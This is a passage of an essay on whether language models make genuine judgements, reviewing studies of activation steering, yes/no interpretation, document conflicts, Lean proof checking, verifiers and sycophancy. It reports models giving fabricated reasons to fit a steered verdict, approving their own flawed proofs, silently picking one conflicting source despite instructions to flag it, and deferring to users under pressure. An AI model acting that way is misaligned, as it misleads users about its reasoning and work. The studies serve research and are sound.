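Lu, Song and Wang looked for something closer to assent. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it support or oppose each one. They then searched its activations for the direction in which they varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's decision. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

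The same direction also separated true claims from false ones. The researchers asked the model about alphabetical order, for example whether "a" comes before "b", and derived a second direction from its activations on these questions. The claims' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995. The match was similarly close for sums such as "1 + 2 = 4". Because the original direction seems to encode both what is good and what the model accepts as true, the researchers call it the Valence-Assent Axis.

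Next, they pushed the model's activations along this axis while it reasoned about questions with known answers. When they pushed it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and answered accordingly. On a question about toads and frogs, it listed the differences between them when pushed towards "No" and cited their biological classification when pushed towards "Yes". When pushed towards a wrong answer, the model most often gave false reasons that fitted that answer. Occasionally it gave correct reasons and then contradicted them.

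They also had the model evaluate controversial claims, for example that aliens have visited Earth. It could argue for either side, but its reasoning got worse as they pushed harder. The reasoning was sound in 67% of cases when they pushed hardest towards opposing the claims, and in only 37% when they pushed hardest towards supporting them.

In these experiments, the researchers imposed the verdict, and the model produced reasons to suit it. Because the model wrote the reasons before its answer, a reader would naturally think it had drawn the answer from them. Reasons produced in this way wouldn't meet Boghossian's taking condition. People also rationalise, and Lu and colleagues compare the effect with motivated reasoning. The experiments show that a verdict can determine a model's reasons, but not that it usually does so when nobody interferes.

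Functionalists might find the axis encouraging, because pushing along it changes both the reasons a model gives and the answer it reaches. In smaller models, the axis also matched the models' own answers more closely than it matched the correct ones. We should expect this of assent, because people assent to what they think is true, which is sometimes false.

However, the axis doesn't fit Frege's view that "Yes" and "No" express the same act of judging, because rejecting a claim puts the model at the opposite end from accepting it. Treating denial as a separate act would remove this conflict, but it wouldn't explain why pushing the model along the axis also changed whether it called news headlines positive or negative. A person who calls a headline negative isn't rejecting anything. Pushing along the axis also affected which of two words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", the model preferred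 when there was no claim to assess. The axis may therefore encode a general tendency to respond favourably, which includes assent.

Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence when a question doesn't ask for a verdict, such as "3 + 8 = ?". If they are right, a push that makes a model answer "Yes" to "Is 91 prime?" might not stop the model from giving 7 and 13 when someone asks for the factors of 91. We would then have to ask which answer, if either, was the model's view.

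### When "yes" changes its meaning

Many tests of what models think count "yes" as acceptance, but a model that prints "Yes" when asked "Is 91 not prime?" might mean either that 91 is not prime or that it is. Conventions also differ between languages. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") normally confirms a neutral negative question, while German has a separate word, *doch*, for contradicting one.

For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. The questions were about short moral stories, for example "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" In one condition, the model had to begin a sentence with "yes" or "no" and then complete it. The researchers scored the opening word by a fixed rule, counting "yes" as affirming the term in the question, such as "wrong". Another model read the whole sentence and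 recorded its claim.

The opening word and the sentence disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. The sentences hardly changed. Across the stories, the verdicts in sentences answering negative questions correlated at 0.94 with the same models' verdicts in free sentences, but at only 0.67 with the scores for the opening words of the same replies.

Small differences in a question's wording could reverse the meaning of the reply's opening word. In English, the opening word followed the rule in 99% of replies to questions beginning "Don't you think", but in only 22% when the question was "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose". In Japanese, even models from the same company differed. For one question, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 mostly followed the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did the opposite.

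The models also favoured "no" after plain questions. On average, they condemned an act about 22 percentage points less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. A model might therefore answer "No" to "Is 91 prime?" partly because of this bias, although the bias is probably weaker for questions with a clear answer. Asking the model whether 91 is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, would be a simple check.

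These results support the view that a model can have something like a stable opinion behind its words. The opinions were also fairly distinctive. For each model in each language, the researchers removed what the models had in common, then looked for the most similar other set of verdicts. When models chose between two written-out claims, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases.

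A stable pattern of verdicts doesn't have to be a set of judgements. A printed etiquette guide contains the same verdicts in every translation, but it doesn't hold any of them true. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have found a language-independent state inside the models. Their stories also had no answer key, so the study can't show whether the models' verdicts respond to anything beyond the conventions they have learned.

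The study corrects a mistake that either side could make, which is to interpret a model's "Yes" or "No" without checking what it refers to. If a model answers "Yes" to one question and "No" to another, a critic should read the rest of the sentence before concluding that the model has no view. A defender should likewise find out what "Yes" affirms before treating a high probability for it as a sign of belief.

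### Taking a side without saying so

A model may also have to choose between other people's claims. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents that contradicted each other. In one case, the first document gave 1922 as the year Ireland gained independence, and the second gave 1985. The model answered 1985 and didn't mention the first document.

Most of the results come from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters. A direction in its activations showed which of two documents it was using. Given one answer based on each document, this measure ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. It still worked when the order of the documents was swapped, and it followed the document the model used, whether or not that document was correct.

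Pushing along the direction often changed the answer. Without a push, the model used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Pushing one way raised this to 74.7%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random pushes of the same kind made almost no difference.

Assefa and Cho also asked the model 1,500 questions and explicitly told it to describe any disagreement between the documents. It mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of its replies, and in 22.4% it both mentioned the conflict and declined to choose. A different direction, at a later layer, partly predicted whether it would do so. In 109 cases where the model had failed to mention the conflict, the researchers pushed it towards mentioning the conflict and away from choosing a side. It then mentioned the conflict in 46 of them.

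The title suggests that the model takes a side before it speaks, but the evidence for this is limited. The direction identified the document best while the model was producing its answer, and much less well at the end of the prompt or the beginning of the reply, so it may partly reflect the answer the model was already giving. The pushes show that this activity influences the answer. They don't show that the model had settled on a side in advance, which is what the yes/no experiments on simple sums were meant to show.

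Even a choice made in advance might not be a judgement. A juror who believes one of two conflicting witnesses has judged that the other is mistaken or lying, and can normally say that they disagreed. A clerk who copies a date from the nearer of two documents has used one and not the other without judging either. The small model seems more like the clerk, because its replies usually didn't mention the conflict between documents even when it was instructed to report it. A defender could reply that the model may have registered the conflict without mentioning it, and that the steered replies suggest it had the information. But to show that it had sided with one document as the juror does, researchers would need evidence that it treated the other as wrong, for instance by relying on it less when answering a later question.

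### How far the results carry

The experiments involved very different models, and only the multilingual study included any of the leading companies' more recent ones.

| Study | Models | Relevance to the strongest models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1 | Fairly good, since the effect was largest in the two most capable models |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters; Llama-3.1-70B for the reports of prefilling | Uncertain, though self-recognition grew with size |
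| Lu and colleagues | Eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters | Uncertain, though the effect on reasoning didn't shrink with size |
| Huang and colleagues | Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol | Good for short replies |
| Assefa and Cho | Qwen3.5-0.8B and, for some tests, Gemma 3 1B | Weak, since larger models may handle conflicts quite differently |

Besides being larger, the strongest models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which could give them more chances to notice an imposed verdict or to rationalise it. Lu and colleagues didn't test reasoning of this length, and Huang and colleagues ran the Claude models without it. Many current models also work as agents, so their own text is mixed with a lot of text from files and program output. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know whether self-recognition works the same way under these conditions.

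Outsiders also have difficulty running these tests, because injecting a pattern or swapping stored activations requires access to the inside of the network, which companies rarely give for their best models. Outsiders can still ask such a model whether it meant what it said, but the answer will depend partly on how its developers taught it to talk about itself. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. A newer model might therefore say "I meant that" more readily than an older one, even if it arrives at its answers in the same way.

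## Checking and certifying claims by machine

A mathematician who referees a paper reads the proof and tells the journal whether it is correct. Certifying a result this way looks like the clearest case of endorsing a claim. Machines now do much of this work. Programs check proofs that nobody has read in full, and language models grade answers, including their own.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in it, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Other programs can help find a proof, but only the kernel can accept one.

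The kernel works with types. In many programming languages every expression has a type, so that "91" has the type of whole numbers. Lean treats statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression that has the statement as its type. Some of the rules are roughly these:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
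- Applying a proof of "if A, then B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- "Not A" means "if A, then a contradiction".

A proof that 91 is not prime is therefore a function that turns any supposed proof that 91 is prime into a contradiction. If 91 were prime, its only divisors would be 1 and 91. But 7 also divides it, because 7 × 13 = 91. The kernel checks the multiplication by carrying it out. If the proof had 7 × 12 instead, the kernel would get 84 and reject it.

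Carroll's tortoise refused to infer B from A and "if A, then B". The kernel can make this inference because the rule is part of how it works, not another premise.

### Is acceptance a judgement?

The kernel is a better candidate for a judge than a decoder, which can't distinguish 91 from 97. Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on whether the proof works. Its acceptance also affects what happens next, since Lean lets later proofs rely on any theorem the kernel has accepted.

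But Lean's kernel will accept a falsehood if a user adds it as an axiom, which is a statement accepted without proof. If someone adds "91 is prime" as an axiom, the kernel will accept it alongside the proof that 91 is not prime. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel will then accept a proof of any other statement. It doesn't search for the error when two of its results conflict, so it lacks what Haugeland called ordinary responsibility. People have to check for suspicious axioms.

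In lectures in Siena in 1983, the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, whose work is among the sources of Lean's logic, distinguished propositions from judgements, much as Frege had distinguished contents from acts of judging. For example, "91 is not prime" is a proposition, and to hold that this proposition is true is a judgement. On his account, a proof establishes a judgement by making it evident to the person who goes through the proof. In this sense, a proof is an act of coming to know something, not a text or a file.

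His theory also contains proofs of another kind, which he treated as mathematical objects. The notation "a : A" means that the object a is a proof of the proposition A. Lean's kernel checks statements of this form. The file contains the object, but it doesn't follow that anybody has performed the act.

A defender of machine judgement might appeal to Martin-Löf's explanation of meaning, on which to understand a proposition is to know what counts as a proof of it. The kernel can sort proofs of "91 is not prime" from failed proofs without error, so perhaps it understands the proposition in the only way that matters. Searle would deny this, as he did for any other program. But even if the kernel does understand the proposition, a judgement in Martin-Löf's sense has to be evident *to* someone, and sorting expressions correctly doesn't show that anything is evident to the kernel.

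A mathematician who learns that the kernel has accepted a proof can reasonably judge that the theorem is true. But unless she also follows the proof, she relies on the program working properly and on the statement in Lean meaning what she thinks it means. Many people similarly know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having read the proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores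 y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof and that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

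So who certified what?

| Who or what | Contribution | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Produced the arguments | Little by itself, since it also produced the ones with errors |
| Lean's kernel | Accepted formal proofs of about 42% of the main results | That each formal proof establishes the statement written in Lean |
| OpenAI | Chose which results to publish | That it thought them significant enough, with a warning about errors |
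| An advisory group of mathematicians | Advised on the release | Nothing about correctness |
| Outside mathematicians | Began to read the manuscripts | Whatever they have checked |

(The advisory group had not endorsed the findings, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.)

By promising corrections, OpenAI has taken some responsibility for the unformalised results, but it can withdraw a claim that no one there ever believed. If nobody has read one of these manuscripts closely, there may be no person who judges its theorem to be true. In that case, the theorem has been judged true only if the model judged it so.

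### What a Lean proof leaves open

Even a Lean proof certifies less than readers may assume. Manuscripts are in ordinary mathematical English, and an AI system usually translates them into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a true theorem and a bad proof. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The bad proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is ever negative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0, for instance, p(x) is 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only Lean's acceptance might conclude that the original argument was sound.

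A pupil might argue that 91 is not prime because it is 9 × 11. If a translator corrected this to 7 × 13, the kernel would accept the proof and certify the pupil's conclusion, even though her own reasoning was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found comparable mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

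They also argue that translating mathematical English faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it in every case. This result is about all possible texts, but it doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking a particular translation. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch about derivatives itself when the researchers asked it to look for discrepancies in that lemma.

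The theorem's statement needs checking too. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an error there causes no failure in Lean, but produces a true theorem that isn't the one people wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a part of mathematical physics. A committee of physicists said they wanted to be convinced that the 1,147-page proof was correct before they released it. They later released the Lean code with an assessment, but still planned to withhold the long document. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the result is a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. Running the kernel again can't resolve this objection, so someone who understands both the code and the prize problem has to judge whether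 they match.

### Picking the best of many answers

Outside formal mathematics, the checker is often another model. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI gave a language model a set of school maths problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct, and submitted the highest-scoring one. This worked considerably better than training a model of the same size to produce one solution. Unlike majority voting, a verifier can pick a correct answer that came up only once.

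The method relies on checking an answer being easier, in some cases, than producing it. Confirming that 7 × 13 = 91 is faster than finding the factors of 91. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply two suspected factors almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that results got worse with more than about 400 candidate solutions, because the verifier increasingly picked wrong ones that it had mistakenly scored highly. A made-up example shows why this is especially a problem for difficult questions. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and receives 1,000 candidates for each of two problems.

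| | Easy problem, where half the candidates are correct | Hard problem, where 1 in 100 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 450 | 9 |
| Wrong and accepted | 25 | About 50 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 95% | 15% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but its approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct on the hard problem. Lean's kernel accepts practically no wrong proofs, so an accepted proof is just as trustworthy if the model failed thousands of times first. A manuscript that only looks convincing is less trustworthy after that many failures.

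First Proof, a set of challenges that mathematicians devised for AI systems in 2026, showed how much checking people still have to do. OpenAI attempted all ten problems in the first round and admitted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several solutions that had looked credible at first. In the second round, at least one AI system essentially solved six or seven of the ten problems, but Scientific American described "copious amounts of garbage" that people had to sift through.

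### Models that grade themselves

A model can also act as its own verifier, but Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy fell when models reviewed and corrected their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that a model that wrote mathematical proofs tended to approve its own work even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes. The verifier could also score a bad proof correctly while citing errors that weren't there, so DeepSeek trained another checker to assess its criticisms.

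Adding checkers can make a system more accurate, but it can't turn an answer into an endorsed one, because each checker's approval would need approval from another checker, and so on without end.

Newer models can be very good at the narrower task of identifying which answer a reply endorses. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to pressure, used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to label more than 100,000 replies by the answer each endorsed. In a sample of 120 cases where the two models agreed, at least two of three human annotators gave the same label in 118. Neither model favoured its own developer. But where a question had a known answer, the graders received it along with instructions not to solve the problem, so they had to understand what a reply claimed without working out whether it was true.

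Asking a model for its opinion of a difficult proof is much less reliable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the 722 manuscripts, and the model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The model may have found an error, or it may have reacted to an implausible claim in a badly written paper, since experts also found some of the manuscripts unintelligible.

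### The same verdict for different reasons

To study how models arrive at such assessments, researchers had six language models rate the reliability of news websites. They compared the ratings with those of two expert services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and also gave the task to non-experts. The models and the non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content from the site and justifying their rating.

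The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but their criteria differed consistently from the people's. The models seemed to rely more on associations between words, showed political asymmetries, and tended to confuse how a text was written with how trustworthy it was. The researchers call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia", and worry that people who delegate such assessments to models will come to accept plausibility in place of verification.

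Different criteria don't by themselves show that the models weren't judging. Two teachers can judge the same essay by different criteria. The important question is whether the criteria are related to reliability. A pupil who decides that 91 is not prime because it "looks like a times-table number" gets the right answer, but her method will eventually give a wrong one, perhaps on 97. A model that relies on style would likewise fail on a well-written site full of falsehoods. Even then, it might be judging badly rather than not judging at all, as people do when they trust a man because he wears a good suit.

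It is also hard to know which criteria a model really used. The experiment observed the criteria that appeared in the models' evaluations, but models can produce reasons to suit a verdict. The researchers say only that word associations could have influenced the ratings.

### Yielding to a user who insists

Yang and colleagues tested whether language models change their answers under pressure from a user, which would make them of little use as referees. They gave eight models 200 questions and then had a simulated user push a particular answer for three turns, with messages such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X." For questions with a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

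| What the user pushed | How often the models ended up adopting it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to the same puzzles that only several clues together refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a political dispute | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

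Models rarely abandoned their answer when they could easily check the user's claim. Those that kept their answer often did the check in their reply, for example by quoting the clue that ruled out the user's answer. A user's claim that 91 is prime would be similarly easy to check, because 7 × 13 = 91.

On the harder puzzles, the researchers counted giving in as a flip if the model nearly always solved the puzzle in other conversations, and as deference if it almost never did. Models flipped in 3.5% of conversations and deferred in 35.5%. Most of the time, then, models that gave in had no good answer to abandon. This makes it less likely that models give up their views just to please the user, at least on puzzles like these.

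Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models again with as much reasoning as possible. Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 70% of the harder puzzles to solving all of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24% to 98%. Neither adopted a single wrong answer on any reasoning problem. (Some of Claude's replies on the largest problems exceeded the length limit, and the researchers left these out.)

Repeating the claim was slightly more effective than bad arguments or emotional appeals. But the user never gave a good reason to change a wrong answer, so the study can't distinguish a model that responds to reasons from a stubborn one. Lean's kernel would never change its result either, however often someone insisted.

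### Moral verdicts that depend on the telling

Models are much less stable on moral questions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had one model rewrite each story in various ways without changing the conflict, and asked four others who was to blame.

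Small changes, such as a different location or one fewer sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the range expected by chance, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models received the same story again. But changing the narration, for example from "I" to "the main person", altered 24.3%. The models were more likely to blame the narrator when the story added that everybody else did, and often also when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong.

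The instructions mattered even more. In a smaller test, one version of the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, and another moved the instructions to a separate system message. These two versions produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. When a third version with no instructions was included, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases. Some of the disagreement among the three may come from the measurement, because another model had to turn free-form advice into one of five verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time.

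It can be reasonable to change a verdict when the narrator changes. People who tell their own story tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a sensible listener might discount it. It is harder to justify a different verdict because the question came before the story rather than after it. Verdicts were least stable in cases where nobody was clearly to blame, where people would probably waver too. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more stable.

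### Consistency without taking sides

A model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing itself to anything. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, designed a measure that detects this. They gave a model some premises and asked, separately, whether a claim φ follows from them and whether its negation, ¬φ, does. If p(φ) and p(¬φ) are the probabilities of answering "yes" to each question, then

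c = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

v = max(0, c − 1)

The commitment score is c, and v measures how far the model contradicts itself. Consistent premises can't entail both a claim and its negation, so a model shouldn't give both a high probability. The model counts as having chosen between them if one probability is at least 0.6 and exceeds the other by at least 0.1.

Here are four imaginary models that have been given the definition of a prime and the equation 91 = 7 × 13:

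| Does it follow that 91 is prime? | Does it follow that 91 is not prime? | c | v | Side taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.68 | Prime |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | Not prime |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | None |

Only the model in the third row gives answers that are both consistent and correct. The bottom row shows a weakness of c, which is nearly the same for a model that gives consistent answers as for one that answers effectively at random. Mohammad and Hasan need the extra rule about taking sides to distinguish the two.

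Of the four small models compared first, Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself least, with an average v of 0.025, but it took a side on only 7.4% of the 204 problems. It held back about as often when the premises settled the matter as when they didn't, so its caution wasn't a response to insufficient premises. TinyLlama took a side on 79.4% and contradicted itself to some degree on every problem. The two models had similar overall accuracy, at 38% and 34%. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so these figures are almost no evidence about the strongest current models. But any test of stability can mislead in the same way, because a model can pass it by never taking a side.

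### When standing firm counts as evidence

On a functional account of belief, a system that holds a claim true gives it up for good reasons but not for bad ones. So if a model keeps its answer when a user only repeats herself, that is evidence of judgement, provided the model would back down if she found a real mistake. The same follows from accounts based on answerability, on which whoever makes a claim has to defend it or withdraw it when challenged. A model that replies by quoting the clue that refutes the user is defending its claim. On Dennett's view, we would have little reason to ascribe a moral belief to a model whose moral verdict depends on where the instructions appear.

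Stability matters less if judging depends on what happens at the moment of judgement. Boghossian asks what led a thinker to her conclusion, and Rödl holds that a judgement is complete in the act of judging. Suppose a woman works out at noon that 91 is not prime, and an hour later a confident friend talks her out of it. She gave in too easily, but she did judge at noon that 91 is not prime.

People often defer to others. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, subjects had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several people secretly working with Asch had all given the same wrong answer. The subjects went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may take what others say as evidence, or they may want to fit in. Yang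 and colleagues compare the deference they found on hard puzzles to taking others' answers as evidence, and the readiness to endorse a user's personal choices to wanting to fit in.

Some of Asch's subjects said afterwards that they had begun to doubt their own eyes. Others had judged the lines correctly all along but gave the wrong answer aloud because they didn't want to stand out.
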